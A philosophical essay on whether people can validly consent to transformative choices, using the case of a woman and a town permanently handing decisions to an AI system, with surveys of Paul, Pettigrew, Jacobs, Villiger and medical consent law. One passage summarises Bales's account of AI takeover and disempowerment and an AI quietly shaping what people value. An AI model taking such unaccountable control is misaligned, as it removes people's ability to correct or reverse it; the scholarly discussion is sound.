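# Valid consent to transformative and unforeseeable choices, including ceding control to AI

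## What consent does, and what makes a choice transformative

Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Medicine and law depend on it, and the person agreeing can usually find out fairly well what will follow. But some choices change what a person values and can do, and nobody can know beforehand what the change will amount to. Philosophers call such choices transformative, a term that L. A. Paul gave its present meaning in a 2014 book. The usual examples are having a child, converting to a religion or gaining a sense one was born without. Permanently handing one's decisions to an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be another, and a whole society could do this as well as a single person.

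Suppose a company offers to have its AI system take over the important decisions in the life of Marta, who is sixty and lives alone, including where she lives, how she spends her savings and which medical treatment she has. The system has done well for other clients. The contract has no end date and no exit, because the company has found that clients who can overrule the system mostly make things worse. A year later, the company makes a similar offer to Marta's town. The system would set the budget, rule on planning applications, allocate school places and direct the police, and the council would dissolve itself. The residents would vote first. Nobody has lied to or threatened Marta or the town. Would a yes make it all right for the company to go ahead?

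### What a yes changes

If the company moved Marta's money and booked her operations without her agreement, it would wrong her repeatedly. Her agreement is supposed to turn the same acts into a service. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, treats consent this way. Kenneth Simons, in an abstract that LexBlog (2026) reprints, describes battery, assault and false imprisonment as intrusions on a person's autonomy, and holds that actual consent removes both the wrong and the liability. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Hurd's own article, *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), opens by noting how odd it is that a mere nod can remove a barrier to what other people may do. *Consent as a compositional act* adopts an account from earlier work in bioethics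 that treats consent as a waiver, in which a person sets aside an expectation that others would normally have to respect.

A waiver has limits because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it, one person consents to another's doing something to them "under a certain description". In its example, a man lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam, but he has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Marta's consent is unusual because she agrees to roughly "whatever the system decides", and that description rules out very little.

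Informed consent, the medical and legal standard for valid consent, is usually divided into five elements. The names vary slightly, but *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, a systematic review, and *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, give much the same list. In the cancer exam, the man has *capacity* if he can take in information and use it to decide. *Disclosure* requires the physician to tell him what the exam involves, its purpose, its risks, and the alternatives. He has *understanding* if he grasps this information and sees how it bears on his own case. His choice is *voluntary* if nobody coerces or deceives him. Finally, there must be an *act of consenting*, which may be a signature or just a nod.

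Marta is of sound mind, nobody is pressuring her, and she can sign. The company can tell her everything it knows, but how much it ought to tell her depends on the legal standard. The encyclopedia entry describes three in use: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this patient would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. On either of the patient-centred standards, the most pertinent fact seems to be what Marta will come to care about once she no longer runs her own affairs, and the company cannot tell her that because it does not know.

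So the problem is understanding, which is often lacking in ordinary medicine too. Many people in drug trials do not understand that they may get a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and not to treat them. Better explanation can, at least in principle, fix this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Paul's work, also mentions experiences whose effects on a person are impossible to comprehend in advance, and better explanation will not help with those.

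Current medical ethics holds that when a capable adult refuses a substantial procedure, performing it is impermissible, even if every physician recommends it and the patient would benefit. If that is right, the quality of the system's decisions cannot substitute for Marta's agreement, and it matters a good deal whether her agreement is valid. Plato would have said that her poor grasp of the system hardly matters if it decides well. In the *Republic* he compared politics with medicine, arguing that just as the sick go to the physician, people who need governing should go to someone able to govern. The company's pitch to Marta and to the town is close to Plato's.

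### Experiences nobody can know beforehand

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. All of your friends have done it and love it, but they say they can't explain it to a human, because you have to be a vampire to know what it is like. Paul argues that you therefore can't compare the two lives by imagining each, which is how people ordinarily make large decisions about themselves. Your friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

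An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it is like before having it. Paul borrows the standard illustration from the philosopher Frank Jackson, whose scientist Mary grows up in a black-and-white room, learns all the science of colour, and still learns something new when she first sees red. Eating durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, for the first time is a more ordinary example. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or values, which eating durian rarely does. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both, and thinks that the first kind of change usually causes the second, because learning what something is like changes what people care about.

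Paul's main real-life example is parenthood. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes a couple who follow the guidebooks' advice to think about what having a child would be like for them, compare it with staying childless, and choose. Paul argues that the comparison fails whichever option they choose. The birth may bring elation or despair, and even someone who knew it would bring elation would not know what that elation was like. She allows that some people become parents without changing much, but they could not have known this beforehand. So a transformative choice is one with at least one option that *may* be transformative in both ways.

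Critics doubt that people can know so little about a transformative experience before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several of their replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that someone with such similar experiences may already have been transformed, so what is transformative varies from person to person. This seems fair, though it makes it hard for others to test whether an experience would be transformative for someone. Marta has lived under other people's decisions before, as a child and perhaps in hospital, but those periods ended, and she could expect them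 to. It is not obvious how closely they resemble a life in which she will never again have the final say.

### The sum and its missing entries

The standard theory of rational choice is a sum. For an action *a*, taken over every state *s* that the world might be in,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where P is the probability of the state if one takes the action, and U, the utility, measures how much one values the result. A rational person picks the action with the highest total. A $100 bet that pays $105 at even odds comes to 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5, so it beats not betting, which comes to 0. Every entry in that calculation was available before the bet.

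Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, sets out Paul's problem in a table, using the example of someone who has never been a parent and is considering applying to adopt.

| | Application would succeed | Application would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | ??? | known |
| Don't apply | known | known |

The empty cell in the table is the value of being a parent. Much of that is what Paul calls subjective value, which is what living through an outcome is worth to the person who lives it. On her account, people assess this value by imagining the outcome from the inside, which they can't do before becoming parents. Marta is in a worse position because her signature brings about the change directly, with no adoption agency involved. Almost every cell in the row for signing has a question mark.

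Paul argues that a more cautious decision rule does not help. Maximin, for instance, ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. But it still requires a ranking of the outcomes, which the chooser lacks.

Pettigrew replies that the missing value can be treated as one more thing to be uncertain about. Suppose that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12, and that the application is sure to succeed. Then applying has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8, and if staying childless counts as 0, one should not apply. Testimony has supplied the missing value. Paul accepts that one can do this, but objects that people who run their lives on other people's averages no longer choose from their own point of view, and so submit to "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Marta could do the same sum with the reports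 of earlier clients, though they, like the vampires, would be reporting after their own transformation.

There is some evidence that people can anticipate transformative outcomes better than Paul suggests. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that imagination is especially unreliable in these cases. It is weaker evidence about whether people can foresee changes in their values, since they can predict their feelings accurately even if their priorities change a lot.

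In a post on the blog M-Phi, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), Pettigrew supposes that you know everything about the values involved in a choice. Before having a child, you prefer your friends' company to the child's, but you know that afterwards you will prefer the child's. You still have one utility function now and another later, and the expected utility calculation has room for only one. Orthodox decision theory uses your present one, although your later self will live with the result.

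Suppose, using invented numbers, that Marta's present life gives her full control of her affairs and half the comfort she could have, while the system would give her all of the comfort and no control. Today she gives control a weight of 10 and comfort a weight of 4, so keeping her present life scores 10 + 2 = 12 and signing scores 4. After some years under the system, she gives control a weight of 2 and comfort a weight of 9, so her old life scores 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 and signing scores 9. She would be right to refuse by her present values but right to sign by the values she would come to have. Pettigrew thinks changing utility is a real problem for decision theory, but unknown utility is no special problem.

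Neither gap by itself shows that Marta's consent would be invalid, because the sum tests whether a choice is rational, and people can validly agree to things that are not rational for them. The gaps do show that she does not understand something important about the offer, and it is disputed whether consent can be valid without that understanding.

### Ordinary risk and irreducible ignorance

Transformative and unforeseeable choices involve more than the ordinary risk that people consent to every day. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 2% chance of nerve damage does not know whether the damage will occur, but she knows that it could and roughly how bad it would be. Only the probabilities are in doubt, and further research or a second opinion could improve the estimates.

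Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that Paul's cases are different in kind because the prospective parent does not know what the possible outcomes are, let alone which one will occur. She may have overlooked a detail, such as the effect of her child's sociability on how much she, as a parent, enjoys spending time with other people, or a whole possibility, such as a state of fatigue in which a person still functions reasonably well. Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the decision table for events that the chooser suspects are there but cannot name.

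They think you can still reason about such a choice by asking how someone exactly like you, but more aware, would value the outcome, and averaging over the answers you think likely. They admit that this principle may rarely apply, because it covers only changes that increase your awareness without also making you a worse judge. Marta cannot know before she signs whether ten years of not deciding things would make her a worse judge, so she cannot be sure the method applies to the decision for which she would most want it.

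Pettigrew thinks unnamed outcomes are less of a problem. He argues in the blog post that people need not know what the experiences might be, as long as they know how good or bad they might be, and that common sense sets bounds on this. For example, however nasty Vegemite is, tasting it will be better than severe pain. Such bounds are enough for choosing what to eat at breakfast, but for a choice that affects most of the rest of a person's life, they are so far apart that they exclude very little. Paul denies that a prospective parent can rationally narrow them at all.

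*Irreducible ignorance* is a lack of knowledge that a person can remedy only by undergoing the change. If Marta could learn what she wants to know from a pilot scheme, her ignorance is reducible and the company should run the pilot. The ignorance that would remain after every feasible pilot makes the choice transformative.

### Delegating and ceding control

People already hand many decisions to others, and most of these raise no difficulty of this kind. *Delegation* is giving another party a task or a decision while keeping the power to check it and take it back. *Ceding control* is giving away decisions that one can then no longer effectively check or take back. An arrangement with a right to cancel still cedes control if nobody is competent to use that right any longer. Marta's contract cedes control outright, though people can also cede it in small steps.

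*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, supplies the vocabulary for what might be lost. The paper is mainly about AI systems that seize power, and a voluntary handover appears only as one of the premises in the case for takeover, but its distinctions also apply to a handover. Bales begins with an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides on training and on who plays where, with the team's consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to call them disempowered.

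Bales uses *domination* only for illegitimate power over others, whether or not the holder exercises it. He is mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests. Marta's system could use its power in both ways. But we can't conclude that her consent fails just by calling the arrangement domination, because consent is one of the things that might have made the power legitimate.

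His other two terms describe losses that occur whether or not anyone agreed to them. *Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming ties with others and finding something worth doing. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, though a town could suffer it on a smaller scale. People can be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales describes a future in which people live well on an Earth they control while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. Marta's town might likewise have excellent schools but no say in how they are run.

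Much of what the town would be taking on is merely uncertain. It could use other towns' experience to estimate costs, error rates, outages, the effect on burglaries and the chance that the company goes bankrupt. Three features of ceding control are more plausible candidates for being transformative, though so far the case for them rests on reasoning about what ceding control involves rather than on empirical evidence.

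Values are the clearest example of what ceding control could change. Bales notes that influencing what people want and believe is one way to exercise power, and that AI systems might indirectly shape a civilisation this way. A system that arranged every large matter in Marta's life could change what she wants over the years, even if nobody intended it. Her skills could change too. She can easily foresee getting out of practice at making decisions, and in that respect it is an ordinary drawback. But she cannot foresee how she would regard the loss afterwards, because the judgement she would use to assess it may also have weakened. The town could also lose institutions. Its residents use a council, contested elections and a habit of public argument to find out that they dislike something and reverse it. If those lapse, the town will form its later view of its choice without them.

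Paul's definitions need adjusting to apply to the town, because a municipality has no experiences of its own. Its residents can each have a transformative experience, but they need not have the same one. Steele and Stefánsson's version applies more easily, because they say explicitly that the unforeseen outcomes need not be matters of inner experience. A town can fail to see what the possible outcomes are, and can come to rank them differently once its institutions have changed.

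The personal question is whether someone can validly consent to cede control when she cannot know how doing so will change her. The social question is whether any procedure, such as a vote, can give valid consent on behalf of everyone the change will affect, including those who refused. One answer to the personal question is that such consent is impossible, because nobody can consent to what they cannot understand. Another is that it is valid as long as the company discloses how much is unknown and Marta understands this when she agrees. Some philosophers hold that she can still choose rationally, either by weighing her later values against her present ones or by choosing in order to find out what she will become. Others hold that her consent lasts only while she can withdraw it, in which case she cannot give the lasting consent that a contract without an exit requires. For the town, the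 democratic answer is that a fair vote can authorise the change for everyone, including those who opposed it.

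## The view that nobody can consent to what they cannot understand

If Marta cannot know what she will care about after some years under the system, perhaps nothing she signs can count as consent to it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Consent is valid only if the person giving it understands what they are agreeing to.
2. To understand it, they must grasp what the outcome will mean to them, given what they care about.
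3. Nobody can grasp this about a transformative outcome before undergoing it.
4. So nobody can give valid consent to a transformative outcome beforehand.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, even when the company is honest and the client is careful. But people also marry and have children without knowing how either will change them, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes a marriage void, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why it applies to some transformative choices and not to others. Most of its defenders have worked on medicine, where the demand for understanding is strictest.

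### From surrogacy to psychedelic therapy

The argument is older than Paul's book. In *Surrogacy and Autonomy*, Dodds and Jones (1989) objected to contracts in which a woman agrees in advance to give up a child she will carry. They argued that even if nobody pressures her, she cannot foresee how the pregnancy will affect her. She may be sure she will feel nothing for the child, and try not to, yet still become deeply attached. Those feelings ought to count in her decision, but she can only take account of them after she has agreed. Terese McFadden, who wrote about her own surrogacy in 1988, realised near the end of the pregnancy that she wanted to keep the baby. Most surrogates in later studies report no regret, though that does not show that they knew beforehand what they would feel.

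This example is persuasive partly because the contract holds the woman to her promise after she has changed. But only a different objection, that she did not understand the promise when she made it, supports the argument above.

*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) applies Paul's ideas to a treatment in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin or LSD with a therapist's support. During the session, many patients lose the sense of a boundary between themselves and the world, and they say afterwards that they cannot describe the experience. Some also come out with different priorities. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said they had changed for the worse. In a trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, participants smoked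 an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried and failed to quit an average of seven times. Those who succeeded often described quitting as one of the least important effects of the study.

A smoker deciding whether to join that trial would weigh the risks against how badly she wants to quit. If the treatment works as it did for some of these participants, it will also change how much quitting matters to her. Jacobs calls the evidence preliminary, and in the pooled analysis at least three-quarters of participants reported no change in their values. But the problem arises even when a choice is only possibly transformative, and nobody can tell a patient beforehand which group she will be in.

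Jacobs concludes that informed consent to the transformative part of this treatment is impossible, but he does not conclude that therapists should stop offering it, because he thinks informed consent has two functions. One is authorisation, which prevents a doctor from trespassing on the patient's body and mind, and the other is helping the patient choose what fits her values. In his view, a patient whom the therapist has properly warned about the treatment's strangeness can authorise it but cannot know whether it fits her values. He therefore accepts the third premise and rejects the conclusion. On his account, the second premise describes what a patient needs to choose well, and she needs less than that to give permission.

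He also answers the problem about marriage by arguing that how much a person must understand depends on whom they are dealing with. Someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has agreed to pay for it, and a drunk gambler who stakes his savings on a roulette wheel has agreed to lose them if the bet fails. Doctors face a higher standard because they know far more than their patients and have a duty to act in their patients' interests. A couple can therefore validly marry while understanding less than a patient must understand to consent to treatment.

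The argument may also cover illness. The philosophers Havi Carel, Ian James Kidd and Richard Pettigrew hold that serious illness is often transformative, since it can leave people depressed, more religious, happier or much the same, and nobody can predict which. If so, the problem extends beyond unusual therapies to any treatment that may leave a patient with a new disease, and to trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Many patients would also already be changing when a doctor asks them to decide.

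### The clinician's dilemma

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, holds that patients have the capacity to decide only if they can use the relevant information. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that transformative decisions make this requirement hard to meet. A patient may understand and remember every fact, but it is hard to see how she could use the facts to decide when what matters to her may change.

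This puts the doctor in a dilemma. If she treats the decision as transformative, she can no longer assume that the patient can weigh the options, so she has no basis for choosing what to tell him. If she treats it as a normal decision, some amount of information should be enough, but she will never work out how much. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon think that doctors nearly always treat these decisions as normal, because nobody has given them guidance on doing anything else. They illustrate the problem with five cases based on real patients, with the details changed.

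One patient, aged 55, had cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Surgeons removed the cancer and rebuilt the area with skin and fat from the forearm. They had explained in depth how this would affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient was satisfied with the explanation. For the first week the patient breathed and ate through tubes and communicated on a whiteboard. After a month the patient could eat soft food and be understood when speaking, but then progress slowed. Six months after the operation the patient was very low in mood and resented the procedure. They did not dispute that the surgeons had told them what to expect, but struggled to say what was wrong.

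It is hard to think of another fact that the surgeons should have mentioned, which supports the third premise, although a person can also be miserable about a loss they foresaw. The conclusion is harder to accept here. Without surgery, the patient would probably have died after a painful and debilitating illness. If the consent was invalid, the surgeons wronged the patient by performing an operation that the patient had agreed to and badly needed. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon do not claim this. They complain that the standard procedure falsely reassures doctors that they have supported such a patient properly.

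In another case, a 50-year-old lost the middle finger of their dominant hand to a circular saw. Surgeons could try to reattach it, but this would require a complex operation and months of physiotherapy. About 91% of fingers reattached after a clean cut survive, according to a meta-analysis that Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon cite, but studies disagree about how much use of the finger patients regain. The alternative was to close the stump, which heals faster but can leave a hand unable to hold small objects securely. The patient couldn't be bothered with rehabilitation, wanted to get back to work, and chose to close the stump. Three months later, they thought they had decided well.

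Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon point out that this patient had never lived with such a hand and could have come to feel very differently about it. The good result may have been luck. But the patient's main reason for the choice was that months of physiotherapy would be tedious and would keep them off work, which they could foresee quite accurately. The second premise leaves out the possibility that people can have a good enough reason for a choice without knowing how the unfamiliar part of it will turn out.

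Refusing both operations would not have avoided the issue either, because the patient's wound might have become infected. Jacobs describes worse cases, in which parents must choose between their child's death and the child's survival with a permanent disability. Either outcome is likely to transform the parents. If doctors could never perform a transformative treatment, such people would still be transformed, but they would have no say in how.

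Doctors already enrol patients in trials of new cancer drugs whose risks they cannot quantify, and few people think this makes consent impossible. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon reply that these doctors can at least name the dangers, such as a severe allergic reaction or death, and that better data would largely solve the problem. They think that in some of their own cases, no amount of data would tell a patient what it would mean to change as a person.

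### Can anyone know beforehand?

Critics of the third premise have mostly used Paul's own example of parenthood. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, distinguishes not knowing which experience one will have from not knowing what that experience would be like. A woman considering pregnancy cannot know whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will get postpartum depression, but this is ordinary uncertainty. Paul needs the stronger claim that the woman could not know what *any* of these possibilities would be like. Harman thinks this is false, since someone who has been depressed before already knows a good deal about what postpartum depression would be like. She also offers herself as a counterexample, because she had loved a close friend's baby in a way that was new to her, and having her own child was then no great revelation. She says parents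 who were astonished should not assume that everybody is.

Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, gives a more general reason for optimism. He argues that what an experience is like depends entirely on its other features and on what the person deciding is like, and that people can find out both in advance. Parenthood, for instance, usually brings less sleep and less money, and plenty of people know how they cope with that. This reasoning works well if the person stays roughly the same, but if the experience changes her, facts about what she is like now may be the wrong ones to reason from.

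Imagination might also do more than Paul allows. In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2020) argues that skilled imaginers can use what she calls scaffolding to reach experiences radically unlike any they have had. Nomy Arpaly, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, agrees that the obstacle is practical, but is less optimistic about people's imaginations. For example, most people have never considered that coffee drunk by a giraffe would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though nothing prevents them from doing so. Whether an important detail was unimaginable or just overlooked may not matter much for consent, since either way the patient signs without considering it.

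The most damaging objection is probably in Cath's *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Cath holds that knowing what something is like comes in degrees, so some versions of Paul's argument may rely on an ambiguity. Plausibly, nobody can *fully* know what parenthood is like before becoming a parent, but it doesn't follow that they can't know enough to judge its value. The argument about consent has the same weakness. Its third premise is most convincing when "grasp" means something close to full understanding, which medicine has never required for consent.

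Paul answered Harman that someone with similar enough experience may already have been transformed. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange on a statistics blog, a critic objects that the argument loses some of its generality once Paul excludes second children and people who have babysat a lot. Paul replies that she never thought all decisions were transformative and that she is focusing on the first child.

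The reply protects the third premise by making it true by definition. If a patient can grasp the outcome beforehand, the outcome is not transformative for that patient. But a doctor then has to know which patients a treatment would transform, and she cannot find out by asking them, because they don't know either. The argument would show at most that some people's consent is invalid, without showing whose.

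Paul's position is strongest where the experience resembles nothing in the person's past. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) gives the example of a man blind from birth who is considering an operation on his retinas. If Paul told him that green would be his favourite colour, he would still not know what seeing green is like. She thinks novels and films also fail to convey what such an experience is like, and challenges anyone who doubts this to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

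Harman's second argument does not depend on imagination. Suppose many people have opened a mysterious box. All of them report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Harman argues that you could then know that opening the box would be good for you while knowing nothing else about it. Paul doubts that such reports settle what to choose. In her example, everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems very content, but this is no reason to have one. Testimony about a transformation is worth much more when someone who has not undergone it can check it. People who have not opened Harman's box can see for themselves that those who have are doing well, whereas outsiders can see that something has gone wrong with the lobotomy patients, whatever the patients say.

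Sarah Moss raises a different doubt about relying on other people's reports. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to explain her view, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who will decline one, or who hasn't decided, does not know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience. To know this, she must be able to rule out belonging to a group with different odds. With transformative experiences, it may be unclear which traits would put a person in such a group.

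Moss is right that averages can mislead in this way, but her standard looks too high for consent. A patient who accepts a 2% risk of nerve damage usually can't rule out that an undiscovered trait raises her risk to 10%. If that meant she did not understand the operation, hardly anyone could consent to surgery.

Paul herself draws a milder conclusion than the argument does. She writes that we should not always expect people facing transformative choices to know what they are getting into, but that we can still hold them responsible for choosing. Responsibility is not the same as valid consent, since a fraud victim may be partly responsible for having been careless. Still, if someone can be responsible for a choice whose result she could not foresee, defenders of the argument need to explain why she cannot validly consent to it.

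### Applying the argument to ceding control

The third premise is stronger for ceding control than for most medicine. Marta could talk to the company's earlier clients, but in reality no one has spent decades with an AI system holding the final say over their life, and no society has permanently handed its government to one. Harman's reasoning about the box requires that somebody has opened it, and the averages that worry Moss would also have to come from such people.

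Marta can still draw on similar experience and imagination. Adults under legal guardianship, residents of care homes and subjects of absolute monarchs could tell her something about living under other people's decisions. Following Kind's suggestion, she might build on their accounts and a trial period with the system to imagine the permanent arrangement. She would learn a lot from a trial about the daily convenience but less about the permanent arrangement, since any effect on her habits of judgement might take years to appear.

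That possible effect might lead Marta to report that all was well because she had lost the ability to notice otherwise. The patient with mouth cancer lost a good deal, but could still tell the surgeons that something was wrong. Elyn Saks and Shahrokh Golshan, whom Jacobs quotes, see a danger like Marta's in psychoanalysis. They compare it to a religious conversion, after which a person could in principle go back but no longer wants to. Irreducible ignorance normally ends once the person has gone through the change, but Marta's might not. If a whole society changed in this way, there might be no untransformed outsiders left to check what its members said.

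The first premise is less certain. Medicine sets a high standard of understanding because doctors have a duty to their patients, and a company selling a service usually has no such duty. But the reasons for holding doctors to that standard seem to apply to the company too. It knows much more about the system than Marta does, and she would depend on the system for longer, and in more parts of her life, than she would on any surgeon. It would be odd to require less understanding from her than from a patient having a finger reattached merely because she is making a purchase. The premise is weaker still for her town, because a vote normally counts as valid whether or not the voters understood what they were voting for.

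The second premise is also weaker for ceding control than for psychedelic therapy, where the patient's inner experience is a large part of the treatment. Much of what matters about ceding control does not depend on what it feels like. Marta can fully understand that the contract has no exit and that nobody will be able to correct the system if it makes a mistake about her medical care. Harman makes a related point about parenthood, which is that moral facts sometimes settle the question. A woman who knows that having a child now would leave relatives in her care without enough food does not need to imagine motherhood to decide. The residents of the town might likewise judge that they have no right to take away their children's say in how the town is run, and they could reach that judgement without knowing how they would feel in twenty years.

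Facts of this kind mostly give Marta reasons to refuse, but she may also have reasons to accept, and she could fully understand those too. She may be exhausted by paperwork or frightened of making a mistake with her savings. Anyone making the argument would then have to show that the part she cannot grasp matters enough to invalidate her consent. This is easier to show in her case than in the cancer patient's, because she is not facing death and can go on living as she does now if the company has to turn her down. But if her consent were invalid for this reason, a capable adult could refuse the offer but never validly accept it, however carefully she had thought about it.

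## The view that consent is valid if the ignorance is disclosed

Villiger thinks it must be wrong to let capable adults refuse such a choice but never accept it. Patients won the right to informed consent so that doctors could no longer overrule them for their own good. If unavoidable ignorance invalidated consent, doctors would have to withhold transformative treatments from patients who wanted them, and patients would again have no say. Villiger holds that a patient can validly consent as long as the doctor openly discusses what neither of them can know. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, a published response to Villiger, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) summarise him as claiming that this ignorance does not *necessarily* invalidate a decision. His claim allows for cases in which it does, and ceding control may be one of them.

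### Giving permission without predicting

On this view, Marta gives permission by signing, and she can do that without predicting whether she will enjoy life under the system. People often give permission without knowing what will come of it. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) mentions someone who lends a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

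Villiger first asks which of the five elements of informed consent irreducible ignorance could undermine. He rules out disclosure, because a doctor who tells a prospective surrogate everything there is to know, and adds that she cannot foresee her own feelings, has met that requirement. The problem must therefore lie in understanding, so whether her consent is valid depends on how much understanding consent requires.

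Millum and Bromwich require the least understanding. In their view, a person must understand that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be permitting. They had argued in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that a competent, uncoerced person still needs some understanding to give valid consent. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, has not consented to the blood draw. But once he knows that the doctor wants to take some blood from his arm, he can validly consent without knowing the risks.

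Tom Beauchamp, who co-wrote the standard textbook of medical ethics, takes a middle position. He thinks that patients need to understand only the material facts, but that missing a single risk can sometimes undermine their understanding. Jacobs, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, requires the most understanding, because he wants it to help patients choose what fits their values. But he also thinks that patients who cannot choose this way can still authorise a treatment, so his view of *valid* consent is closer to Villiger's than his conclusion suggests.

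Irreducible ignorance doesn't undermine consent on Millum and Bromwich's standard, but it is a serious problem on Jacobs's. Villiger therefore needs to show that Jacobs requires too much and that an ignorant patient can meet Beauchamp's standard. Against Jacobs, he points out that several philosophers think a transformative choice can fit a person's values. He also denies that consent requires such a fit. He argues that doctors have to explain treatments because they know more than their patients and could otherwise decide for them. When neither knows how a treatment will change the patient, the doctor has no such advantage.

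Under Beauchamp's standard, one of the material facts is that the treatment may change the patient in ways nobody can foresee. A patient can understand this without being able to imagine the change. Similarly, someone can buy a house knowing that it has a locked room whose key is lost, without knowing what is in the room. The buyer would have a complaint only if it turned out that the seller had the key.

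### When the other party knows more

Millum and Bromwich make a similar point with a pair of cases. Suppose an experimental drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. An honest researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be others. A secretive researcher also knows about C but tells her own volunteer exactly the same thing. Both volunteers agree to take the drug with the same understanding of it. Millum and Bromwich think that the honest researcher's volunteer gave valid consent and the secretive one's did not, which seems right.

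If so, the difference between the two cannot be how much the volunteer understands. Millum and Bromwich argue that the secretive researcher took control of the decision by controlling what the volunteer could consider. They call this fraudulent disclosure, although it need not involve bad intentions. A researcher who keeps quiet about a risk to spare a volunteer worry may also invalidate the volunteer's consent. To avoid this, the person asking for consent must disclose any information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant to the decision, and judges the other person would reasonably expect to hear.

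Separating disclosure from understanding helps explain why medical research continues even though participants understand so little of it. In a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, observes that if patients had to understand everything doctors disclose to them, malpractice would be widespread. But the 29% had a false belief about their own treatment, not just a lack of information, and it is less clear that honest disclosure by the researchers would make their consent valid.

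### Valid consent to a bad choice

A person can validly consent to something even if choosing it is irrational. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient can validly refuse a treatment that even she considers best for her. If only rational choices counted, whoever judged which choices were rational would have the power that consent is supposed to give the patient.

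If Marta signed because the salesman reminded her of her brother, she would be choosing badly, but the company might still have her permission. A very strange reason might be evidence that she lacked capacity or had misunderstood the offer, but then the incapacity or misunderstanding, rather than the reason itself, would undermine her consent.

However, valid consent does not always make it right to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who is joining an early trial of a brain stimulation implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while his doctor explains the trial, then skims the form and asks nothing. He may understand enough to give valid consent to the surgery, but Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him seems wrong. They explain this by a separate duty of care, which requires researchers to help participants decide well, and to try harder the more a participant has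 at stake. If anyone has such a duty to a person ceding control of most of their life, they should give that person a lot of help.

### What the law asks of doctors

The leading British case on disclosure is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not warn her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. This happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients are aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information in narrow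 circumstances, for instance when disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health.

A patient would probably find it significant that a treatment might change her values, so a doctor who knows of this possibility should mention it. But *Montgomery* does not oblige the doctor to predict the change. The case also concerned negligence. In battery, English courts treat consent as real once the patient understands in broad terms the nature of the procedure. The law thus separates disclosure from understanding, much as Millum and Bromwich do.

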